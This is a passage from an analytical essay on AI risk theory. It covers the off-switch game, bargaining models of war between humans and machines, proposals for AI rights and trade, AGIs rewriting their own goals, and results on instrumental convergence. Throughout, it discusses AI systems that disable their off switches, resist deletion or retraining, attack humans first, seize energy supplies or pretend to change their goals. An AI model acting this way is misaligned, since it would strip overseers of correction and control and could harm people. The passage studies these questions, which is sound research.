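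In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but left it there, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. This resembles the neglect of the village in the water example, except that here the assistant had nothing to gain from leaving the bystander trapped.

An assistant trained to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned less reward. The researchers gave the two people equal weight and acknowledge that no choice of weights is obviously correct.

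These percentages count any fall in empowerment, however small, so they don't show how large the losses were. The bystanders also followed fixed rules, whereas real people would complain or find a way round. The experiment does show that a helpful assistant can reduce a third person's control without having any reason to want that, and that its objective can matter more than its abilities.

### The power to switch a machine off

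The ability to stop a machine is more directly rivalrous, because a machine can guarantee that it will stay on only if people have lost the ability to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a robot would leave a human able to switch it off. The paper, which Russell co-wrote, supplies the mathematics behind his proposal that machines should be unsure what people want.

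The robot in their game is considering an act. It wants whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know how good the act would be for her. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell her what it plans to do and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot's act is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot defers to her and she always judges correctly, she allows the act only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs one time in ten, she allows 90 percent of good acts and 10 percent of bad ones, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5, still much better than acting at once.

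| The robot's choice | If it is 60% sure the act is good | If it is certain the act is good |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 6 | 10 |
| Defer to a human who errs one time in ten | 5 | 9 |

A robot that is certain the act is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring, and it expects to lose a point if the human errs one time in ten. A less certain robot might give the act a probability p of being worth +10 and otherwise value it at −10. If the human errs with probability e, acting has an expected value of 20p − 10 and deferring has an expected value of 10p − 10e. A robot that leans towards acting therefore does better to defer when e is less than 1 − p, that is, when the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. At 60 percent confidence, the robot defers to anyone who errs less than 40 percent of the time, but at 95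 percent confidence it bypasses a human who errs one time in ten.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always judges correctly, the robot never has a reason to disable its off switch, and it strictly prefers to defer if it thinks the act could be either good or bad. Deferring is valuable because the robot learns about the act from the human's decision. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would never be worth more than the better of acting and switching off. In the example, deferring to a coin toss would be worth only 1.

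If a robot's beliefs about an act's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring to the human over its best alternative is σ² × s − |μ| × c, where s measures how much more likely the human is to allow an act as its value rises, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The advantage tends to be greater when the robot is less certain and the human responds more reliably to what is good for her.

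A robot can also be right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But a machine that judges far better than adults, and knows it, would have the same kind of reason not to defer to them.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use. In simulations, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justified lowered the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. In the game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

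The most important assumption is that the robot wants what is best for the human. Doubt alone would not make Bostrom's paperclip machine defer. It might be very unsure how to make the most paperclips, but it learns nothing about how to make paperclips from a person who switches it off to save her own life.

Later papers relax some of the other assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the human communicate her preferences to a robot that estimates them with machine learning. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even uncertainty is not always enough. In the paper's numerical example, a robot that is 60 percent sure still acts at once if the human errs half the time.

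*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to a sequence of situations, with the off-switch game as a special case. In that case, the machine's reason to ask comes from the rewards it has learned, not from built-in doubt about what the human wants, so uncertainty is only one possible source of deference.

### Valuing people's welfare and valuing their control

A machine can value people's welfare without wanting them to stay in control. Suppose it has 100 units of energy and always sends the human the 60 she wants, but keeps control of the only valve. She is as warm as she would be if she ran the system herself, but if she changes her mind about how much she needs, she can only ask the machine for a different amount. If H(W) depends only on the energy she receives, she has lost nothing. If she also cares about who controls the valve, H(W) has to include that,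 and the machine's control of it conflicts with what she wants.

The same applies to humanity as a whole. People could be healthy and comfortable and still be disempowered if a machine made the important decisions and they could never overrule it.

In the preprint *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that even a machine that values human welfare may prefer to be overridden less often, because an override might stop it from achieving its goal. The machine could make overrides less likely without harming anyone. The argument depends on the machine treating its goal as settled and expecting overrides to correct neither the goal nor its mistakes in pursuing it. Clark accepts that the preference can reverse if the machine is unsure of its objective, as in the off-switch game. He also acknowledges disagreement about how often real machines have settled goals.

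For example, the robot that is certain its act is good wants only what is best for the human, but it prefers not to ask her because it expects her occasional errors to lose her a point. If its certainty is justified, she is better off when it doesn't ask. But if such acts are good only six times in ten, she gets an average of 2 points when the robot acts without asking, compared with 5 when it asks.

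## Whether conflicting desires lead to a fight, a bargain or coexistence

Two agents can want incompatible things for years without fighting over them. Neighbours who both claim the same strip of garden may go to court, split the strip or only grumble about it. Supporting the fifth claim in the chain, that the machine acts on its reason to seek power, therefore requires explaining when conflicting desires lead to open conflict, in which agents spend resources to defeat each other.

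Scholars of war also ask when conflicting desires lead to a fight, and Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe a change in how the field answers. Older theories held that states fight because they seek victory, while newer ones treat war as a failure of bargaining. In an interview published by IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, a speaker illustrates the older view by explaining the Second World War through Hitler's desire to expand into eastern Europe. On the newer view, countries still need something to disagree about, but a theory of war must also explain why they failed to settle it.

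### Why a costly fight leaves room for a deal

The political scientist James Fearon gave the bargaining view its standard form in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fighting uses up things both sides value. If they could agree in advance on a split that reflects the likely result of a fight, they could share what the fight would have used up.

Suppose humans and a machine have 100 units of energy between them, and each side always wants more. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and the machine wins with probability 0.7. Whoever wins, the fight does harm equivalent to losing 10 units for the machine and 15 for the humans. The machine can therefore expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 units from a fight, and the humans 0.3 × 100 − 15 = 15. Both sides do better under any deal that gives the machine more than 60 units but less than 85, leaving the humans more than 15. The range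 is 25 units wide because the fight would do 25 units of harm in total.

A stronger machine leaves far fewer splits that both sides would accept. If it wins with probability 0.99 and uses up only 1 unit in fighting, it can expect 98 of the 100 units from a fight, so it accepts nothing less. The humans expect to lose more by fighting than they could win, so they would accept any split. Peace is still possible, but the machine gets between 98 and 100 units and the humans keep at most 2, which would be a disaster if they needed 60 to live.

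The deal a machine would accept depends on its desires as well as its strength. Suppose this dominant machine can use only 70 units. Victory is worth 70 to it, so it can expect 0.99 × 70 − 1 = 68.3 from a fight. It would accept a deal that left the humans as much as 31.7 units.

### Why deals fail

Fearon gave three explanations for why wars happen anyway: private information, an inability to commit, and stakes that cannot be divided. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He limits his analysis to machines with roughly human-level power, which could threaten people but would suffer real losses in fighting them. He thinks the model does not apply to machines that are far stronger, just as it does not apply to people who step on ant-hills.

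Private information about each side's strength can prevent a deal. Suppose the machine in the original example believes it would win nine times in ten, while the humans believe it would win only five. The machine demands at least 80 units, but the humans will give it at most 65. With these costs, no deal is possible once the machine's estimate of its own chances exceeds the humans' estimate by more than 25 percentage points. The two sides can't easily fix this by talking, because a weak side also has a reason to claim that it is strong.

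Goldstein expects disagreement over who would win a war to be an unusually bad problem between humans and machines. The outcome would be hard to predict because scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of winning, no such war has ever taken place, and AI systems can behave in surprising ways in unfamiliar situations. Two sides that are equally uncertain might still settle on the same odds, so Goldstein adds reasons to expect disagreement. Machines may analyse evidence very differently from people, and people who assume that AI will always be docile may put their own chance of victory at 100 percent and see no need to bargain.

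An inability to commit to a bargain can cause a fight even when both sides know everything. Suppose there are 100 units of energy a year for two years, and whoever wins a fight keeps all of it from then on. The machine has a 0.3 chance of winning this year, but better hardware will raise this to 0.9 next year. The costs of fighting are still 10 and 15.

If the humans attack now, they can expect 0.7 × 200 − 15 = 125 units, and the machine can expect 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50. Both would prefer a peace that gave the machine between 50 and 75 units over the two years. But next year the machine could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a fight, so it would no longer settle for 75. Even if the humans took all 100 units this year, they could count on at most 120 in total, so they do better to attack now.

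Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from gaining power later. He notes that Fearon thought rational parties may be able to keep bargaining when power shifts gradually. Sudden shifts are more dangerous, and Goldstein gives reasons to expect them from AI. Larger systems sometimes gain abilities abruptly, and machines that help to improve machines could speed up AI development.

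Some deals would change the balance of power between humans and machines. A machine that agrees to have an off switch is weaker in every later negotiation, and so are humans who agree to let a machine improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to it would shift some power to the machine.

A bargain can also fail simply because the stakes can't be divided. Suppose only one side could have the 100 units in the first example. Giving the machine either 0 or 100 units would fall outside the range of 60 to 85. The parties could still draw lots, with a 70 percent chance for the machine. This would be worth 70 units to the machine and 30 to the humans, so both would prefer it to fighting. But the loser would have to accept the result when it could still fight, which is again a problem of commitment.

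Even if a fight breaks out, the two sides may be able to limit it. Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, Goldstein argues that human armies limit wars by relying on conspicuous lines that both sides recognise, such as rivers or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. But machines may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

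His proposed remedies address these causes. People could measure AI capabilities better and cap how fast they grow. They could also create the missing lines, for example by giving machines a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a "price list" that matches each human city with a computing cluster.

### Why each side might attack first

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law makes the commitment problem worse. An AI system is its owner's property, and the owner may delete or retrain it at will. A company has commercial reasons to do this even to a system that is only partly misaligned, because a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent is worth less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. A system that can foresee this has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to treat the police and the government as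 threats, because they would take the company's side.

In their model, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack or ignore the other side. Human attacks include shutting an AI down or retraining it, so work that a company regards as routine maintenance can count as an attack. The company benefits from this work, but everyone bears the risk of retaliation. The table gives the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second.

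| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking gives it a payoff of 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

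Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that the winner gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that striking first is better than defending. They acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game. If attacking a peaceful opponent yielded only 2,500, for example, each side would do better to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same. They say they chose their version partly because it is the hardest to escape.

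Threatening machines with punishment would not help, in their view, because a machine that already expects to be shut down has little more to lose. They also consider giving machines a basic right not to be deleted. Humans could still make the machines work for them, but would have to treat them somewhat better. A machine that obeys might then get a payoff of 1,500, and the humans 3,500. Both sides would prefer this outcome, since the machine would get 1,000 by rebelling and the humans would get 3,000 by leaving the machine alone.

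This peace is fragile. Suppose a successful attack on a peaceful opponent yields a payoff of 3,999 instead of 5,000. To make obedience as good as rebellion for the machines, humans would have to transfer 1,000 to them, which would leave the humans with 2,999. Humans would then do better to leave the machines alone, but in that case the machines would do better to attack. Respecting the right also only makes humans worse off, so machines have reason to doubt that humans will keep doing it.

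### What contracts and property would change

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because the courts might not survive a fight to enforce it. But courts could enforce small exchanges. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked.

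In an example of a single sale, each side gets 1 if they don't trade and 3 if both keep their word. Without a court, a party that cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0, so neither side trusts the other enough to trade. With a court, a party that cheats gets only 2, so both do better by keeping their word.

Three points is very little compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack, but the parties can trade again and again, while an attack ends the trading for good. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001. If trade can continue indefinitely, the choice between trading and attacking looks like this:

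| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, but still does best to attack if it expects an attack. Peace therefore depends on each side's confidence that the other will trade. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights could help build this confidence by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

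The calculation gives future exchanges the same weight as present ones. If the future is discounted heavily enough, no number of exchanges makes trade worth more than attacking, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. For example, if each exchange counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. Trade is worth more only if the discount per exchange is below 0.06 percent. That condition may be easy to meet when the parties trade thousands of times a day, but not if they trade rarely or the machine expects humans to cancel its rights. The payoff from attacking could also rise as the machine grows stronger.

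Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research in which Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims had less religious conflict. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade between countries found about twice as many studies linking it to peace as to conflict. But all these cases involve humans on both sides, and neither side could replace everything the other had to offer.

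### Whether people would have anything to sell

Machines might at first buy land or computer chips from people, but Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this trade would keep the peace only until people had sold those resources. After that, peace would last only if human labour were worth buying.

One argument is that machines could gain from hiring people even if machines did every job better, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. In the same way, a machine that wants to discover prime numbers might hire people to maintain its servers. Its robots could do the work better, but controlling them would take computing power that it could use to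 look for primes.

Whether a machine gains more from hiring people or replacing them depends on which resource it is short of. Suppose a technician needs 60 units of energy to live, and a robot could do her job with 20 units of energy and five hours of computing time. If the machine has plenty of energy but too few chips, hiring her saves five hours of computing time. If it is short of energy, replacing her with the robot frees 40 units. Salib and Goldstein accept that a machine limited by energy would have a strong incentive to seize the supply and let people die. They suggest that a very capable machine might end the energy shortage by building fusion reactors, and chips would then be the limit again.

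Yudkowsky and Soares reply that trade protects only those whose survival is worth more than the resources they use. This follows from Yudkowsky's point about opportunity cost. The technician's work is worth 20 units of energy to a machine short of energy, but keeping her alive takes 60.

Comparative advantage assumes that both parties keep what they own whether or not they trade, so it doesn't answer this reply. Alice can hire Betty or do her own taxes, but the law forbids her to take Betty's house. Whether such a law would bind a powerful machine is the point in dispute. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee Betty a wage she could live on. If a robot can do the technician's job for 20 units of energy, a machine that cares only about energy won't pay the technician more than 20.

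The losses a machine would suffer in a fight can protect people whose work is not valuable enough to protect them on its own. In the technician's case, the machine gains 40 units by replacing her, so it leaves her alone if it would lose more than that by removing her. Salib and Goldstein suggest increasing these losses, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if machines attacked. Humans could get by without such chips more easily than machines could. If a machine could win with almost no losses and had no use for human labour, Salib and Goldstein agree that people would die whether or not machines had rights.

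Salib and Goldstein therefore hope that rights will reduce the danger during the period when machines are dangerous but not yet overwhelming, which they expect to be long. But rights could also shorten that period, since a machine with property can buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on duties, such as a duty not to improve their own abilities without human oversight, and would deny machines broad rights to privacy and to copy themselves. They argue that where rights make a difference, they are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, because conflict is practically certain without them. This conclusion depends on the payoffs in the first table being right.

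### Wolves, bees and plankton

A more hopeful argument starts from nature, where powerful agents with different goals often live side by side. Sometimes both benefit, which biologists call mutualism. Ethiopian wolves wander among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, even though the young would be easy prey. The leading explanation is that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents while the wolves keep other predators away. People could do terrible damage to bees, but they have good reason to protect them because bees pollinate crops.

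In other cases the agents avoid each other. Swimmers and jellyfish can harm each other, but moving away is easier for a swimmer than exterminating jellyfish. Rival companies, and even criminal gangs, usually look for new markets rather than try to destroy each other, partly because a desperate opponent can do damage out of proportion to its size. Most often, the agents are indifferent, as people are to most plankton.

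People who argue this way don't think greater intelligence would change the pattern, because a machine clever enough to destroy humanity easily could also find easy ways to avoid it or work with it. Grace has asked why people don't trade with ants, which could be very useful in spaces too small for us. The main obstacle may be that we can't communicate with ants, whereas people and machines can communicate with each other.

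These examples are good evidence that different goals need not lead to extermination, but a poor guide to how often they would. People and plankton rarely compete for anything, so we can learn little from them about agents that want the same energy. Indifference can also be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest species whose habitat people wanted for something else. Bees are safe partly because nobody has a cheaper way to pollinate crops.

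As a machine becomes more capable, it also loses less by fighting humans, but it doesn't lose less by avoiding them. Suppose the humans hold 40 units of energy and the machine wants every unit it can get. The energy it would lose by fighting might fall from 10 units to 1, but if it leaves the humans alone, it still goes without the 40 units they keep. A machine that needs only 30 units and already has them loses nothing by leaving people alone, so the examples from nature fit it much better.

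Some forms of coexistence would also be a kind of defeat. Supporters of the argument suggest that a machine might look after people much as people look after cats, and point out that pet cats don't have to hunt for food. But owners also decide where their cats live and whether they breed.

### A machine that changes its own goals

If a machine can't make a believable promise because of what it wants, it might change what it wants. Bostrom expected most machines to protect their final goals, since a machine that stops caring about paperclips will make fewer of them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe an exception. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human abilities or better.)

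In an example from Miller and colleagues, Alice can be nice or mean to an AGI, which promises her a reward for being nice. She is mean because she foresees that, once she has been nice, the AGI will gain nothing by giving her the reward. If the AGI could visibly change its goals so that it strongly disliked breaking promises, she would believe it, and the AGI would do better even by its original goals. Miller and colleagues set out three conditions for such a change: the AGI must expect to do better by its old goals, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its goals at least in part.

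This could prevent the fight in the two-year example. The humans attacked because the machine would demand at least 80 units in the second year. Suppose the machine promises to take only 65 and changes its goals so that breaking the promise counts as a loss of 20. Fighting in the second year is then worth 80 − 20 = 60 to it, which is less than 65, so it keeps the promise. The humans get 135 units over the two years instead of the 125 they could expect from attacking, and the machine gets 65 instead of 50.

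Miller and colleagues also imagine an AGI that wants only paperclips and fears its programmers will turn it off. It changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes, and later adds the flourishing of humanity. It rewrites its code so people can check the change more easily. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is strong enough to do so.

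It is hard to check whether a machine has really changed its goals because, as Goldstein points out, people can't easily see how AI systems reach their decisions. A machine that only pretended to change would get the same trust without giving anything up. Even the AGI in the story worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism that will switch its old goals back on. Reputation is an imperfect substitute for checking, because a machine can gain more from one large betrayal than from keeping a good reputation, and because a machine that can change its goals may stop caring about its reputation.

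A machine can also change its own desires to make its threats believable. Omohundro suggested that a machine might add a desire for revenge to deter attackers, even if taking revenge would leave it worse off. The AGI in the story adds an enormous dislike of giving in to blackmail. Such changes may prevent some attacks, but if an attack happens anyway, or if each side has bound itself to refuse the other's terms, the fight could be much worse.

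Miller and colleagues see these cases as counterexamples to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, that almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment. They accept a weaker version, that almost any combination is possible in some environment. In a fiercely competitive world of many AGIs, they expect almost all of a machine's original goals to give way to goals that help it survive, which need not include concern for people. With only a few powerful rivals, they expect smaller changes. A machine that is by far the most powerful agent has no reason to change its goals to please anyone.

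## What the model can predict and what it cannot

Nobody yet knows the details that would determine whether a capable machine would fight people, trade with them or change its own goals. Some supporters of the argument reply that the most important prediction doesn't need these details, because we can sometimes predict where a process will end without predicting any of its steps.

### The chess master and the drive to the airport

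Yudkowsky illustrated this idea with the chess champion Garry Kasparov in a blog post, *Belief in Intelligence*. Suppose Kasparov plays "Mr. G", a grandmaster who isn't in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. In any position, he would guess the same move for either player, the one that looks best to him. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his prediction of the outcome, which is that Kasparov will win.

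In his second example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town. But he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

Some readers found this less remarkable than Yudkowsky did. One pointed out that anyone can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat set to 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on. Another noted that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, though gravity isn't intelligent. A third replied that you need to know only how the pinball tends to bounce at each point to predict its path, but you also need to know that Kasparov is trying to win to predict his game.

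Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the same idea for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a supplement on the book's website, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they write that they couldn't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17, but could easily predict that it would beat them. They claim that as machines that act in the real world get smarter, it becomes harder to predict exactly what they will do, but easier to predict that they will get the result they are aiming for.

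Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* approvingly quotes two other examples from the book's introduction. Nobody knows which numbers you will pick in a lottery or which will come up, but you will almost certainly not win. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but the ice will melt.

These examples work differently from the chess game. Nothing steers the ice cube, and the prediction is safe because almost every path leads to the same result. Yudkowsky and Soares need both kinds of reasoning. The chess example supports their claim that the machine will get what it wants, but their conclusion that people will die also requires that almost anything it might want would kill them. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) makes a similar claim, that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us. It adds that not knowing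 the specifics doesn't make a good outcome as likely as a bad one, just as a lottery player doesn't have a 50 percent chance of winning merely because there are two possible outcomes.

That is right, but we know the odds in a lottery because we know how the numbers are drawn. Nobody knows the odds for a future machine's goals, and the theorems about random desires showed that the answer can depend on how one counts the possible desires.

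### What the chess example takes for granted

Yudkowsky claims to know Kasparov's motivations only "within the confines of the chess board". If someone had bribed Kasparov to lose, his skill would make a loss more certain, and an observer who hadn't heard about the bribe would confidently and wrongly predict a win. People might likewise know that a machine is very good at satisfying its desires without knowing what those desires are. They could then predict only that it will probably satisfy them.

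The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* points out that a trained chess program doesn't react when its opponent makes an illegal move, look for extra games to win, or try to lure weaker players into mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" in a weaker sense. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) review of their book, explains that they mean only that the program defends its pieces, takes its chances and ends up winning. This is enough to predict a game in which both sides follow the rules, but not one in which an opponent unplugs the machine.

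Third, in chess we know how large the gap in skill is. A player rated 1,000 Elo points above an opponent should score about 99.7 percent of the available points, but this assumes that both start with the same pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts the program AlphaZero at about 3,500 points and a grandmaster at about 2,500. At an estimated 200 points per pawn, playing without a queen would take about 2,000 points off AlphaZero's rating, leaving the grandmaster 1,000 points ahead.

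This conversion is crude. In a more direct test, described in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played ten games against a version of Stockfish that started without its queen, and lost only one.

The test may make skill look less valuable than it is. A machine that studied its opponent's weaknesses might have done better than Stockfish, and outside chess, the cleverer side can sometimes improve its position before the other side notices there is a contest. But the easy prediction that Stockfish will win applies to games with equal starting positions. People currently own the power stations, factories and armies, so a machine that wanted to take control would start at a disadvantage.

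### Predicting a machine whose goals are unknown

Tarsney asks how much one can predict about a machine whose goals are completely unknown. He describes its situation as a decision tree that branches wherever the machine makes a choice or chance intervenes, and ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the machine does at every choice, which may include tossing a coin. Each strategy produces a lottery over the outcomes, and Tarsney measures the machine's power by the range of lotteries it can produce.

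Suppose a machine controls a ship that will end up in Lisbon, Oslo or Tunis. The three ports are the outcomes, and a lottery gives the probability of reaching each one. Tarsney assumes that the machine maximises expected utility, although he doubts the argument that any highly optimised system must do so.

The model represents ignorance of the machine's goals by drawing its utility function at random, under three conditions. First, the draw favours no outcome over another, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes, such as Lisbon and Oslo, gives an equally likely function. Second, it excludes no type of preference, so every range of utilities has some chance of being drawn. Third, it is practically certain that the machine will not value all outcomes equally, since it would then have no goal.

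Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that knowing some utilities tells you nothing about the others. This only partly answers the objection to independent draws, because his first condition still treats every pair of outcomes alike. Under that condition, two ways of counting sheep can't resemble each other more closely than either resembles a world full of paperclips.

Suppose the machine has to choose between two positions, one of which gives it more power. Tarsney defines three strengths of instrumental convergence:

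- **Weak:** a machine with random goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other.
- **Strict:** it is more likely to choose the more powerful position.
- **Absolute:** it chooses the more powerful position with probability 1.

Each must hold for every way of drawing the utilities that meets his three conditions. The strength depends on what "more powerful" means, and he considers four possible meanings.

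| Tarsney's relation | The first position gives more power than the second if | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers every lottery the second offers, and others too | Strict |
| Interiority | the second's lotteries all lie strictly inside the range the first offers, so the first can improve on them in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
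| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

As an example of inclusion, suppose one position lets the machine choose any of the three ports and another lets it choose only Lisbon or Oslo. If Tunis is its favourite, it picks the first position. Otherwise both positions offer its favourite, and it tosses a coin. If the machine always has a single favourite, it picks the first position two times in three.

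To illustrate interiority, suppose a ship without a rudder drifts to each of three ports with probability 1/3. With a rudder, the machine steering the ship can raise the probability of any one port to 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for each of the others. The rudder can make the machine's preferred port more likely, whichever port that is, so any machine that cares where it ends up will want one.

Relabelling lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes, but the results are weaker. Tarsney's example of permuted inclusion has three outcomes, which we can call Lisbon, Oslo and Tunis. One option gives a 1/2 chance of Lisbon, 1/3 of Oslo and 1/6 of Tunis. The other lets the machine choose between two lotteries. The first lottery gives Lisbon 1/3, Oslo 1/2 and Tunis 1/6, and the second gives Lisbon 1/6, Oslo 2/3 and Tunis 1/6. If we swap the labels "Lisbon" and "Oslo" in the first option,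 it becomes the same as the first lottery, so the second option gives more power. But a machine takes the second option only if it prefers Oslo to Lisbon, and a machine with random goals is equally likely to prefer either.

With permuted interiority, a course that gives the machine extra freedom is more likely to be chosen than an otherwise similar one, but not certain to be. Suppose one course gives Lisbon a 60 percent chance and Oslo and a third port 20 percent each. Another gives Oslo 60 percent and the other two 20 percent each, but also lets the machine shift a few percentage points between any of the ports. A machine that strongly prefers Lisbon still takes the first course, while one that likes Lisbon and Oslo about equally takes the second because it can use the added freedom.

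### What machines would give up for more power

Gallow's objection that it is trivial to say power without drawbacks is useful seems to apply to these results. Tarsney replies that the results also have implications for cases with drawbacks, because if a position is better in the sense of interiority, every machine with a goal will accept at least some small risk to reach it.

How much risk the machine will accept depends on its goal. Suppose that trying to fit the rudder might accidentally send the ship straight to the port the machine values least. A machine that gives 1 point to Oslo and nothing to Lisbon or Tunis scores 1/3 on average by drifting and 1/2 by steering, so it will try to fit the rudder if the chance of an accident is below one in three. A machine that gives 1 point each to Oslo and Lisbon and nothing to Tunis averages 2/3 by drifting and 3/4 by steering, so it will try only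 if the chance is below one in nine.

Tarsney thinks his results also cover some of the items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed machine can't influence anything, so it has only one lottery left. If an intact machine could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival gives it at least as many options as destruction. Free information can't remove any options either, because the machine can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power may improve a machine's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is, though Tarsney admits that this idealises them quite a bit.

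He also accepts that real choices rarely fit inclusion or interiority exactly, because almost every choice opens some possibilities and closes others. For example, a machine that spends a year building a factory can't spend that year exploring the sea.

### Why no ranking by power is complete

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict, for every pair of positions, which one a machine with random goals will probably choose, unless we know more about where the machine's goals come from.

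In his counterexample, there are n possible outcomes, and the machine has two options. The first rules out any one outcome the machine chooses, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/(n − 1). The second makes any one outcome it chooses three times as likely as each of the others, so that outcome has a chance of 3/(n + 2) and every other has a chance of 1/(n + 2). The table shows what two machines expect from these options if there are ten ports.

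| Machine | Rule out one port | Make one port three times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: 0 for one port, 1 for every other | 1 | 11/12, or about 0.92 |
| Hard to please: 1 for one port, 0 for every other | 1/9, or about 0.11 | 3/12, or 0.25 |

The machine that is easy to please has only one disastrous port to avoid, so it rules that port out. The machine that is hard to please likes only one port, so it takes the option that makes that port more likely.

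A draw that produces only one of these types of machine violates Tarsney's second condition, because it excludes other preferences. But a draw can meet the condition and still produce that type with a probability as close to 1 as you like. Depending on the draw, a random machine can therefore be almost certain to take one option or almost certain to take the other. Any measure that ranks one option above the other will be wrong for some population of machines.

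Tarsney considers one natural measure, which is the highest probability the machine could give a set of outcomes, averaged over every possible set. With three ports, ruling one out scores about 0.69 and making one more likely scores 0.65. With ten ports, the scores are about 0.56 and 0.58, so the order reverses. In both cases the machine that is easy to please prefers to rule out a port, while the machine that is hard to please prefers to make one more likely.

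Other machines want different kinds of control. A machine that finds about half of all outcomes excellent and the rest terrible mainly wants to reach one of the excellent outcomes and doesn't care much which. A machine that finds all but a few outcomes about equally good wants control over those few. Predicting which kind of power a machine will seek therefore requires some information about its goals, which the theory was meant to do without.

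### When nearly all power is within reach

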